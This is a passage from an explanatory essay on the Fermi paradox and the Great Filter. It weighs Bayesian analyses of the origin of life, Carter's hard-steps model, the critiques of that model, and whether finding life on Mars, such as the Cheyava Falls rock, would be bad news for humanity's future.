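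The estimate for life falls by up to 37 powers of ten, while the estimate for lifespan never falls by much more than half. A simpler case shows why. Suppose that two factors reduce the number of civilisations. The difficulty of life arising could reduce it by anything from 0 to 100 powers of ten, and the difficulty of surviving by anything from 0 to 8, with all values equally likely. We then learn that the total reduction is at least 20 powers of ten. Survival can't account for that on its own, whereas most of the possible values for life can. The average reduction from life therefore rises from 50 powers of ten to 58, while the average from survival rises only from 4 to 4.06.

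Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible. They add that the conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven powers of ten, or if *f*꜀ proved radically uncertain.

A further condition matters more for the Great Filter, which concerns whether a civilisation ever expands, not how long it stays detectable. The calculation for the last row of the table uses only the rate at which civilisations appear, *N*/*L*. Lifespan cancels out, so the estimate of it could hardly have changed, and the calculation does not allow for a civilisation that dies before it settles anywhere. For the row above, Sandberg and colleagues fixed the chance that a civilisation takes over its galaxy at 1 per cent. Neither calculation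 considers a future filter that stops all but one civilisation in a million. A reader who is as unsure about expansion as about the origin of life would have to spread the update over both.

### How much rests on the origin of life

In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, Fodor argues that the paper's method is biased towards an empty universe. A fraction can't be greater than one but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so added uncertainty mostly adds very low values. Even the discovery of another possible route to life could widen the range and so make life look rarer. This would be a fair complaint against someone who widened the range because of such a discovery. But the asymmetry is real, because life can't begin on more than all habitable planets and might begin on almost none.

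Fodor also objects that the result depends on the unusual curve for the origin of life, and the calculations support this. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, the curve for life alone still gave a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When Fodor instead drew the range for life from published estimates, as for the other factors, that chance fell to 0.004 per cent. With the values he prefers, in which life begins on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, the chance that we are alone is practically zero for the observable universe and 6 per cent for the Galaxy.

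Fodor's lower limit relies on a 2002 paper by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, who inferred from the early start of life on Earth, with 95 per cent confidence, that life begins on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) replies that Lineweaver and Davis started by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This seemingly neutral assumption allows only one chance in a thousand that life begins on fewer than one planet in a thousand, so their confidence came largely from the assumption rather than the evidence.

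So Fodor's range is too narrow, but nobody has derived a spread of 50 powers of ten. A much smaller spread would still make an empty sky unsurprising. If we keep the other ranges and cut the standard deviation for life to ten powers of ten, a rough calculation still gives about a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. At five powers of ten, the chance is about 1 per cent, and an empty sky starts to look surprising again.

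Our own existence might also count as evidence. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) re-runs the model with a lower limit on the number of civilisations, based on the existence of at least one. This reduces the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 48 to 32 per cent, and in the observable universe from 26 to 2.4 per cent. The starting figures differ from those in the original paper, but a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 powers of ten, would produce them. Whether our existence can set such a limit depends on disputed rules for counting observers.

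Other critics accept the calculation but doubt its importance. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2019), a blog post with the same title as the paper, the astronomer Jason Wright says that people have understood since Drake's day that *N* might be zero. He adds that the same curves allow very large values of *N*, which is a reason to keep searching. Sandberg and colleagues claim to have shown only that an empty universe is plausible. If the universe is empty, some factor must still be tiny, so dissolving the paradox does not remove the Great Filter.

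### From silence to doom

The result does weaken the step from an empty sky to a bleak future. Suppose that before looking at the sky we give a 10 per cent chance to some danger that stops practically every civilisation at our stage, and otherwise expect most of them to expand. The danger would make silence certain. Without it, we would see silence only if we were alone. If *q* is the chance of that, the probability of the danger after we see the silence is

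$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,q}$$

| Estimate of *q* | Chance that we are alone (*q*) | Probability of the danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone almost sure of company | 0.1% | 99% |
| *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* | 2.4% | 82% |
| Published guesses, recombined | 10% | 53% |
| Ranges chosen by Sandberg and colleagues | 38% | 23% |

The 10 per cent is only for illustration, but the pattern holds for any starting figure. Anyone who is confident that civilisations are common should find the silence alarming. The silence can multiply the odds of doom by at most 2.6 for someone who accepts the ranges in the last row.

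### Crowded or nearly empty

In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), Kipping and Lewis (2024) reach a similar picture of the universe with fewer assumptions about biology. They borrow a thought experiment from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which a chemist has a jar of an unknown compound and many beakers of water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in half only if its properties were balanced so finely that small differences between beakers decided the outcome.

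They apply the same idea to civilisations. Divide space into sites, such as planets, and let *F* be the share that civilisations occupy. New ones appear at a rate λ_B per empty site and die out at a rate λ_D per occupied site. When births and deaths balance,

$$(1 - F)\,\lambda_B = F\,\lambda_D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = \frac{r}{1 + r}, \quad r = \frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_D}$$

If *r* is 1,000, civilisations occupy 99.9 per cent of sites. If *r* is one in 1,000, they occupy 0.1 per cent. We don't know even roughly how large *r* is, so Kipping and Lewis treat each power of ten as equally likely. Nearly all the probability then falls where *F*, the fraction of sites occupied, is close to 0 or 1. They reject values near 1 because searches have found nobody and because Earth itself had no technological civilisation for almost all of its history. That leaves a nearly empty universe, unless *r*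 falls in the narrow band between. A survey of 10,000 stars has a good chance of success only if *r* is well above one in 10,000. If *r* could be anything from 10^−30 to 1, only four of the 30 powers of ten, or 13 per cent of the probability, lie above one in 10,000.

This conclusion also depends on a long tail of very low values for *r*. Kipping and Lewis see no firm lower limit on *r*, and they deny that our existence sets one. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can see, so most regions as large as that part could be empty, and we would still have to find ourselves in one that wasn't.

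Their balance of births and deaths does not suit civilisations that spread and never die out. Kipping's later model of expansion between galaxies includes no deaths, yet it produces the same all-or-nothing pattern. In that model, raising the launch rate about 700-fold increases the occupied share of the universe from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. That is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the rate, which spans dozens of powers of ten.

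A nearly empty universe needs a large filter, but Kipping and Lewis note that this filter could lie at any step. A small *r* can mean that civilisations rarely arise or that they die quickly. Lifespans between a century and ten billion years cover only eight powers of ten, so an extremely small *r* would point mostly to rare births, and so to a past filter. The case is less clear for expanding civilisations, because the launch rate also includes the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand, and nobody has established a lower limit for that chance either.

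## Could the improbable steps lie behind us?

If the Great Filter lies in the past, at least one step in the history of life on Earth has happened on almost no other planet. We can't rerun that history to see how often the step would happen. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found indirect evidence in the date when humans appeared.

### Carter's coincidence

Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all, so intelligent life appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life. This is odd, because the pace of evolution depends on biology, while the lifetime of a star depends on nuclear physics and gravity. These unrelated timescales could easily have differed by a factor of a million.

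Carter considered how long evolution typically takes to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth. If it takes far less time than the Sun lasts, observers should have appeared when the Sun was young. If it takes about as long as the Sun lasts, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If it takes far longer, most planets never produce observers before their star dies. Observers on the few exceptions still have to appear within the star's lifetime, so they find, as we do, that their planet's age is comparable to that lifetime. Carter chose the last option and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

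*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) defines a "hard" step as one that would eventually happen given unlimited time but is unlikely in the time available. For example, rolling two sixes in a row is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

### Five locks in one hour

Suppose you have one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. You will almost certainly fail. Hanson worked out how long each lock takes in the rare attempts that succeed:

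| Lock | Expected time without a limit (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, but in successful attempts each of the two takes about 14 minutes on average, and about 14 minutes remain at the end.

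To see why, suppose that step *i* happens at a constant rate λᵢ once the previous step is complete, so that its expected wait is 1/λᵢ. The probability density for a wait of *t*ᵢ is λᵢe^(−λᵢ*t*ᵢ). If the available time is *W* and the step is hard, λᵢ*W* is much smaller than one, so the exponential stays close to one throughout the window. For *n* hard steps the joint density is then

$$\lambda_1 e^{-\lambda_1 t_1} \times \dots \times \lambda_n e^{-\lambda_n t_n} \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n$$

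The waiting times have dropped out of the right-hand side. Every way of dividing the window into *n* waits and a remainder is therefore equally likely, and each of these *n* + 1 pieces has the same average length, *W*/(*n* + 1). The rates affect only how often the whole sequence succeeds:

$$P \approx \frac{(\lambda_1 W)(\lambda_2 W)\cdots(\lambda_n W)}{n!}$$

So we can't infer how improbable a hard step was from how long it took on Earth. The dates can at best suggest how many hard steps there were.

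### Counting the steps

With *n* hard steps, the last one happens on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the window. Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen. Humans then arrived about halfway through, which suggests one or two hard steps. Later climate models gave a shorter window. As the Sun brightens, plants will die either from the heat or because the weathering of rocks removes too much carbon dioxide from the air. Estimates of the time left for complex life now range from about 0.8 to 1.9 billion years. With a window of six billion years, humans arrived five-sixths of the way through, and Carter revised his count to five steps, or six if life began on Mars.

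Here are the intervals for a version with four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, animals and humans. Complex cells, or eukaryotes, have a nucleus and make up all animals, plants and fungi.

| Interval | Length (billion years) |
|---|---|
| First oceans (4.2 billion years ago) to life (3.8) | 0.4 |
| Life to complex cells (1.8) | 2.0 |
| Complex cells to animals (0.6) | 1.2 |
| Animals to humans (now) | 0.6 |
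| Humans to the end of complex life (1.0 from now) | 1.0 |

The intervals average just over one billion years, but individual intervals should vary a lot. If the four steps fell at random within the 5.2 billion years, the longest interval would average 2.4 billion years and the shortest 0.2 billion. The real intervals are well within what the model allows.

The model allows many other histories too. With only one hard step, there would still be a 19 per cent chance that humans arrived when Earth had no more than a billion habitable years left. With twelve, there would be an 8 per cent chance that at least a billion remained. Hanson thought there were about nine hard steps, spaced about 0.3 billion years apart, in which case Earth should remain habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years. Climate models give longer estimates, which favour fewer hard steps.

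The count of hard steps could also be too low. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that can undo a step. In this version, a world that reaches intelligence probably went through the later steps in quick succession, before a disaster could reverse them. Hard steps can therefore come in clusters, and some of the rapid changes of the last 500 million years might be hard steps.

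### How long would each step usually take?

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead fixed the number at four and used the dates of the steps to estimate how hard they were. The steps are the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language. They assumed that the expected wait for each step could be anywhere from about five minutes, roughly how fast a bacterium can divide, to 10^10 billion years, with every power of ten equally likely.

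They then updated these probabilities with Bayes' rule. For each combination of waits, they calculated the probability that the steps would happen when they did on Earth, and divided it by the probability that all the steps happen before Earth becomes uninhabitable. The division corrects for the selection effect that only planets where every step succeeded have anyone to do the calculation. As the waits grow, this ratio settles at *n*!/*W*^*n*, where *n* is the number of steps and *W* is how long Earth stays habitable. The dates therefore can't distinguish a wait of a thousand billion years from one a million times longer, though they count strongly against very short waits.

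| Chance that all the steps happen in time | Three steps, before using the dates | Three steps, after | Four steps, before | Four steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% | 18% | 0.03% |
| Above 1 in 10^12 | 51% | 6% | 39% | 1.4% |
| Below 1 in 10^24 | 16% | 70% | 29% | 89% |

The three-step version leaves out sex. The bottom row describes odds so poor that we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

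The conclusion that intelligence is unlikely on any one planet survives large changes to the assumptions. In the three-step version, the longest expected wait allowed would have to fall to about six billion years before a planet was as likely as not to have a better than one in ten chance of producing intelligence. But the bottom row depends on the upper limit of 10^10 billion years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit is arbitrary. If no step could have an expected wait of more than a thousand billion years, three steps could reduce the chance only to about one in 40 million, which would leave a vast number of civilisations among 10^22 stars.

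The calculation also assumes that each step could have happened at any time after the one before it. If conditions on Earth prevented a step for a long time, the delay does not show that the step was hard.

### Did Earth hold evolution back?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans appeared late because Earth could not support them earlier. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. People can't live permanently with less than 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. So humans could not have lived here for the first 91 per cent of Earth's history, however easily evolution might have produced them.

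This undermines Carter's coincidence. If the window for humans opened 0.4 billion years ago and closes 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now, we arrived in the first 17 to 29 per cent of it. Such an early arrival would be compatible with one hard step within that window, but with three, its probability would be about 2 per cent at most.

Oxygen explains the earlier dates less well. Complex cells probably needed no more than 0.4 per cent of today's oxygen level, which was available soon after the first rise, but the first firm evidence of them dates from several hundred million years later. Geologists disagree about whether animals had to wait for more oxygen. Photosynthesis produced the oxygen, so it can't have needed oxygen to begin. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early oceans may have been too hot for photosynthesising bacteria, but many climate models give much cooler oceans.

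They also question the usual reason for calling a step hard, which is that it happened only once. Other lineages might have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The ancestors of plants and algae gained photosynthesis over a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it independently, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If these three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

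Alternatively, an easy step might happen only once because the first lineage to take it prevents others from following. Existing bacteria would eat or outcompete any new form of life, and the oxygen they release destroys the chemical conditions in which life probably began.

Carter had already answered the argument from oxygen in 2007. Living things produced the oxygen, so he counted its rise as part of evolution and either a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen may have been inevitable, given enough time. They accept that if it was not inevitable, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

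Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested the objection in advance. They assumed that intelligence was impossible until vertebrates lived on land, 340 million years ago, and that the step before it was impossible until oxygen rose 800 million years ago. Short waits became much more probable, but they still found a probability of over 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence is below one in 10^12. In their ordinary two-step model, that probability was 34 per cent before they used any dates. But much of the 60 per cent again comes from allowing waits of up to 10^10 billion years.

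Mills and colleagues' argument weakens the timing evidence for hard steps, especially the most recent ones, but it does not show that any step was easy. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. To judge whether any step was easy, we have to look at the steps themselves.

### The origin of life

Lineweaver and Davis took life's early start on Earth as a sign that life begins easily. However, if intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, any planet with observers must have had an early start. Spiegel and Turner's *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) found that the early date is compatible with life being arbitrarily rare, because the result again depends mainly on prior assumptions.

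Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, reduced this dependence by comparing two hypotheses directly: that life starts quickly on planets like Earth, and that it hardly ever starts. Let *T* be the length of the habitable window and *t* the time from its beginning to the earliest evidence of life. If life starts quickly, an early date is no surprise. If life hardly ever starts, successful planets have starting dates spread over much of the window, and one as early as Earth's is less likely. When *t* is small, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least

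$$\frac{T}{2t}$$

The minimum applies when intelligence is itself very hard to evolve. With microfossils 3.47 billion years old as the earliest evidence, the odds are only about 3 to 1. Disputed carbon traces in crystals 4.1 billion years old raise them to nearly 9 to 1. More recently, biologists have used genetic differences to estimate that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, put this date into the formula. *T* is 5.3 billion years and *t* is 0.2 billion, so the odds are 13 to 1. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.)

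Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now give a 7 per cent probability to the view that life hardly ever starts. But the odds depend on a new date that may not hold up, and on treating everything between the first life and intelligence as one step. If four hard steps followed the origin of life, an early start would be less surprising on any planet with observers, and the odds would fall to between 5 and 6 to 1. Kipping also notes that life could start quickly in Earth-like conditions and still be rare because those conditions are rare.

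In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) also favours a quick start to life, by a factor of more than ten, but counts our existence as evidence for it. This requires rejecting Carter's view that observers would find life in their past however rare it was.

### Complex cells

Complex cells appeared about two billion years after life began, and all those alive today share one ancestor. They most likely arose when a bacterium came to live inside another simple cell, an archaeon, and the bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

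Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe two reasons to think it was difficult for complex cells to arise from a bacterium living inside another simple cell. Modern complex cells swallow other cells with elaborate machinery that simple cells lack, so it is unclear how the bacterium got in. Once inside, it would have leaked stretches of DNA that interrupted the host's genes. Modern complex cells cut these interruptions out before they make proteins, and the nucleus gives them time to do so. The first hybrids had to evolve these defences before the damage wiped them out.

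These difficulties make complex cells a good candidate for an improbable step, but nobody can calculate a probability from them. Simple cells may have merged several times. Some fossils from the period are hard to classify, and Mills and colleagues suggest that they could be the remains of separate mergers whose descendants died out. Hanson adds that the crucial change might have come long before the first fossils, in populations too small to leave any.

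The next stage, multicellular life, is a much weaker candidate because it has evolved more than 40 times. Unlike most other complex multicellular organisms, animals have cells that can swallow other cells, but their single-celled ancestors already had this ability.

### Intelligence and language

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that human-like intelligence must be very improbable, because only one of about 50 billion species on Earth has evolved it. But the components of this intelligence are common. Crows and octopuses use tools, although their last common ancestor was probably a small worm. Hanson points out that brain size relative to body size has also risen fairly steadily in birds and mammals over the past 65 million years. Large brains therefore don't look like the result of one rare accident.

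Several human-like species, including Neanderthals, lived at the same time as ours and then disappeared, perhaps because of us. We would therefore expect to be the only such species left on Earth even if intelligence like ours evolves easily once the right animals exist. Kipping's 2020 analysis puts the odds that intelligence is rare at only 3 to 2.

If there was a hard step here, it may have been language. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, identify symbolic language and the genetic code as the two most difficult transitions. The genetic code assigns three-letter sequences of DNA or RNA to amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A cell needs proteins to read the code, but must read the code to make them. Language is similarly circular, because words are useless without listeners who know the rules, and people learn many of those rules through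 language.

An algorithmic bottleneck is a transition that requires a set of symbols, machinery that interprets them, and a loop in which the encoded information helps to build or maintain the interpreter. In one model, the transition is a game in which molecules or people benefit from using the same code. A narrow route may lead to a shared code, but copying errors and free riders push populations away from it. This makes the shared code a saddle, a balance point that attracts populations from some directions and repels them in others.

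Prokopenko and colleagues offer a conjecture about why these two steps might be hard, but they do not calculate how often evolution would get past them. A code and its interpreter could also have improved together from crude beginnings. RNA can both store information and speed up chemical reactions, so early life may have needed no separate interpreter. Simple gestures or calls can be useful without grammar.

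### How hard is hard enough?

A step can be hard in Carter's sense and still contribute little to the Great Filter. Suppose there were five hard steps, each with an expected wait ten times as long as Earth's habitable window. The chance of completing all five would be (1/10)^5 divided by 5!, or about one in 12 million. If one star in a hundred has a suitable planet, there are 10^20 such planets, and the five steps would still leave about eight trillion civilisations. To reduce the expected number to one, each step would need an expected wait of about 20 trillion years, but the fossil dates would look much the same as they would with the shorter waits.

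Astronomers could test whether the steps are hard by looking at the atmospheres of other planets. According to Mills and colleagues, if life starts easily but photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard, we should find many planets with signs of life but few with oxygen-rich air like ours. If there are no hard steps, atmospheres of both kinds should be common, with the oxygen-rich ones on older planets. But surveys can't show that a step is hard enough to be the Great Filter. If astronomers examined 1,000 suitable planets and found no life, they could conclude only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such planets have it. A confirmed second origin of life would be much more informative, because it would show that life's origin is not extremely improbable.

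Red dwarf stars offer a less direct test. They can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. Since the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available, a planet habitable for that long would be about 40,000 times as likely as Earth to complete two of them, and over a billion times as likely to complete four. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs unsuitable for complex life, since otherwise we would expect to find ourselves on one. If climate models showed that these planets are as suitable as Earth, this would be strong evidence against the idea that there were several hard steps.

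The best evidence that a step is hard enough would come from the chemistry or biology of the step itself. If a step requires 67 independent accidents to happen together, each with a one in two chance, the chance of success is less than one in 10^20 per attempt. Researchers would then have to estimate how many attempts occur on a planet, which could be enormous in an ocean full of molecules, and show that no easier route exists. Lineweaver has objected that life elsewhere might not pass through the same transitions, a point disputed in a letter to the journal *Inference*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if a much easier route to intelligence existed, we should expect our own ancestors to have taken it.

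Nobody has yet made such a calculation for any of the candidates. The origin of life could account for the whole filter, because its chemistry allows for extremely small probabilities, but the early date of the common ancestor is some evidence against this. That objection doesn't apply to complex cells, which appeared much later. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that biologists will be able to explain some of these steps only as extraordinary accidents. If chemists found an easy route from simple molecules to a living cell, or biologists got two simple cells to merge into a complex one under natural conditions, more of the filter would have to lie elsewhere.

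## Would finding life elsewhere be bad news?

If the origin of life is the improbable step, almost every other world should be lifeless. Finding life elsewhere would therefore count against one of the most reassuring explanations for why we have detected no alien civilizations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Where Are They?* (2008) that we should hope to find only "dead rocks and lifeless sands" on Mars.

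Suppose that bacteria once arose on Mars independently of life on Earth. Life would then have begun twice around one star, so it would probably have begun millions of times in the Galaxy, and its origin couldn't be the reason we see no other civilisations. Later steps would have to explain more of why we see none. Some of those steps are in our past, so we could still hope that the filter is behind us. A fossil trilobite would be worse news than bacteria, because it would show that complex cells and multicellular life had also evolved on Mars. A fossil vertebrate would leave little for the filter to be except the rise of intelligence or something still ahead of us. Bostrom saw no reason to expect humanity to be luckier than most other civilisations at our stage. He also accepted that the filter could lie partly behind us and partly ahead, so a sterile Mars would not show that we are safe.

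Finding that life began twice in the Solar System would not quite prove that life is common. Earth and Mars formed from the same cloud around the same star, so they share the first of Hanson's nine steps, the right star system. If suitable systems are extremely rare, life could begin easily in ours and almost nowhere else. Finding life around another star would be better evidence that life is common.

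### Where the probability goes

A small example shows how much the future filter gains. Suppose the whole filter lies at one of four places, and that after taking the silence into account we give 50 per cent to the origin of life, 20 per cent to complex cells, 10 per cent to intelligence and 20 per cent to the future. If the origin of life is the filter, the chance that Mars had life of its own is practically zero. Otherwise, let it be 10 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives

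$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{life on Mars}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.4$$

| Where the filter lies | Before looking | Mars never had life | Mars had simple life | Mars had animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 50% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Complex cells | 20% | 19% | 40% | 0% |
| Intelligence | 10% | 9% | 20% | 33% |
| Future | 20% | 19% | 40% | 67% |

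Suppose we give the origin of life a 50 per cent chance of being the filter, later past steps 30 per cent and future steps 20 per cent. Finding simple life on Mars would then double the probability of a future filter to 40 per cent, but the filter would still more likely be behind us, because the probability for later past steps would also double, to 60 per cent. The discovery doesn't change the ratio between the remaining candidates, so someone who began with 5 per cent for the future and 45 per cent for later past steps would end with only 10 per cent for the future. After such a discovery, it would matter much more whether complex cells are as hard to evolve as they seem.

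Bostrom hoped to learn that Mars never had life, but that would be weak evidence by comparison. It would reduce the probability of a future filter only from 20 to 19 per cent, because Mars would probably have been lifeless even if life begins easily.

### When life elsewhere is good news

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested Bostrom's argument without putting the whole filter in one place. They used three probabilities: *r*, that a suitable planet develops simple life; *s*, that simple life leads to a civilisation at our stage; and *q*, that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. If there are *N* suitable planets, the chance of silence is

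$$(1 - rsq)^N$$

Finding simple life on one planet multiplies the weight of each combination of values by *r*, which favours large values of *r*. Finding a civilisation at our stage multiplies it by *rs*. In both cases, *rsq* must still be tiny to explain the silence.

The effect on *q* depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities that we assign before seeing the evidence. Verendel and Häggström tried three. The first treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each factor. They doubted this one because, like Lineweaver and Davis's assumption about life, it all but rules out very small values. The second prior makes every power of ten down to 10^−100 equally likely. The third does the same but sets *r*, *s* and *q* equal to each other, on the idea that some universes favour complexity at every level and others are hostile to it throughout. With 10^22 planets, their model gives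 these averages for *q*:

| Prior | Silence alone | Silence and simple life | Silence and a civilisation at our stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 3.8% | 2.0% | about 10^−19 |
| All powers of ten equally likely | 0.42% | 0.35% | about 7 × 10^−22 |
| Powers of ten, all three factors equal | 2 × 10^−10 | 2 × 10^−8 | 3 × 10^−8 |

The first two priors support Bostrom, but under the second, finding simple life would hardly matter. The factor *s* can be almost arbitrarily small, so it can account for nearly all of the filter that we could no longer attribute to *r*. Finding a civilisation at our stage would be far worse news because only *q* would be left to explain the silence.

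Under the third prior, finding life is good news, since it suggests that we live in a universe that favours complexity, but it is little comfort. If all three factors are equal, the silence implies that each is below roughly one in 20 million. Finding simple life raises the average *q* about a hundredfold, but only to about one in 40 million. Verendel and Häggström thought this prior too extreme, but they proved that finding life is still good news if we mix in a small enough share of the first prior, so that no combination of values is ruled out. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about how the steps are related, and nobody has good evidence for one.

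### Life that travelled

Asteroid impacts have thrown pieces of Mars to Earth, where people have found them as meteorites. Microbes might have made the same journey inside a rock. If so, life on both planets would have a single origin, and we would learn little from it about how often life begins.

In the four-way example, suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that life travelled between the planets, wherever the filter lies. Finding simple life on Mars would then raise the probability of a future filter from 20 to 30 per cent instead of 40, and there would still be a 26 per cent chance that the origin of life is the filter. If living Martian microbes used our genetic code, they would probably be related to us, while a very different biochemistry would suggest a separate origin. If we found only minerals left by long-dead microbes, we might never know whether they were related to us.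 Shared ancestry would matter less for animals, because if only microbes had travelled, the steps from microbes to animals would still have happened twice.

Evidence that life spreads easily between stars would be worrying for a different reason. In "At Least Two Filters", a 2010 blog post reprinted in the collection *Our Past*, Hanson considered the possibility that giant clouds of gas collect microbes from the stars they drift past and pass them on to new stars. One origin of life could then seed hundreds or even billions of planetary systems. Even if that origin was extremely rare, its rarity would not explain why none of those systems had produced a visible civilisation, so unless we happened to be first, there would have to be a second, later obstacle. Hanson thought that if there was only one big step, it had to be multicellular life, because single cells could carry all the earlier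 advances from star to star. But multicellular life arose many times on Earth, which makes it a poor candidate.

### Signs of life and signs of technology

Telescopes may eventually tell us how common life is around other stars. They would look for biosignatures, such as oxygen and methane together in a planet's atmosphere, and technosignatures, such as industrial gases or waste heat. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, worked out what different combinations would suggest and roughly how many habitable planets astronomers would have to observe:

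| Planets with life | Inhabited planets with technology | Suggested position of the filter | Planets to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | In the past, or there is no filter | 50 |
| Common | Rare | In our recent past or near future | 100 |
| Rare | Common | In the past, at the origin of life | 300 |
| Rare | Rare | Probably in the past, though another could lie ahead | 3,000 |

The third case has two possible explanations. Perhaps life hardly ever begins but nearly always leads to technology, and civilisations then stay in their own star systems because travel between the stars is impossible. Or perhaps life began once and a civilisation carried it to many planets.

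A large space telescope could examine about 60 rocky planets in the zone where liquid water is possible. If none had biosignatures, astronomers could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most one such planet in 20 has detectable life. The survey would put a looser limit on how common technology is. If one planet in 20 did have life, the 60 would include about three inhabited worlds, and finding no technology on them would show only that at most 64 per cent of inhabited planets have it.

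We would learn little about our future from finding even 100 inhabited planets without technology. Suppose every inhabited planet has life for four billion years and a civilisation for one million of them. At any moment only one planet in 4,000 would have a living civilisation, so a survey of 100 would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one. Astronomers would see almost the same thing if intelligence never evolved on any of them.

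Experts disagree about whether it would be good news if life and technology were both common. Haqq-Misra and colleagues call it cause for celebration, because many civilisations would have survived the dangers we face and learned to live within their planets' limits. Hanson (2021) takes the opposite view in his Overcoming Bias post *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*. The journalist Dylan Matthews had written that if UFOs were alien probes, they would be a hopeful sign that somebody had got far beyond our level. Hanson replied that such aliens would still not have become visible on an astronomical scale, so their existence would move the filter above their level, and further into our future, without making it smaller. He also thought that any aliens who had come here would probably be trying to stop us from expanding.

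The two sides worry about different outcomes. Finding many long-lived civilisations that never expand into space would be good news for human survival but bad news for human expansion. If we care mainly about extinction, detecting many modest technosignatures should reassure us, unless those civilisations are young and earlier ones died out.

Hanson's title is also too broad if it covers every possible observation. If finding life on a planet raises the probability of a future filter, then finding none must lower it at least slightly, because the probabilities after each possible result must average out to the one we started with. He is right that if a wider search for expanding civilisations still finds none, this implies a larger total filter. But finding that the planets we survey are lifeless suggests that more of the filter lies in the past.

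### The spotted rock on Mars

In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover examined a reddish rock called Cheyava Falls in a river valley that once fed a lake in Jezero crater, and drilled a core named Sapphire Canyon from it. Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues (2025), in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*, reported that mudstones in the area contain organic carbon, dark specks 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across, and larger spots with distinct rims. The specks and rims are rich in iron minerals, probably vivianite (an iron phosphate) and greigite (an iron sulfide). These minerals seem to have formed at low temperature, when organic matter passed electrons to iron and sulfur in the mud. On Earth, some microbes get their energy from such reactions.

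NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) calls the finding a potential biosignature, meaning it might have a biological origin but scientists need more data to decide. Heat or acid could produce the same minerals without life, but the rocks show no sign of either. Organic compounds might also drive the reactions, though nobody knows whether those in these rocks could do so at low temperature. The project scientist, Katie Stack Morgan, said non-biological explanations were less likely but the team could not rule them out.

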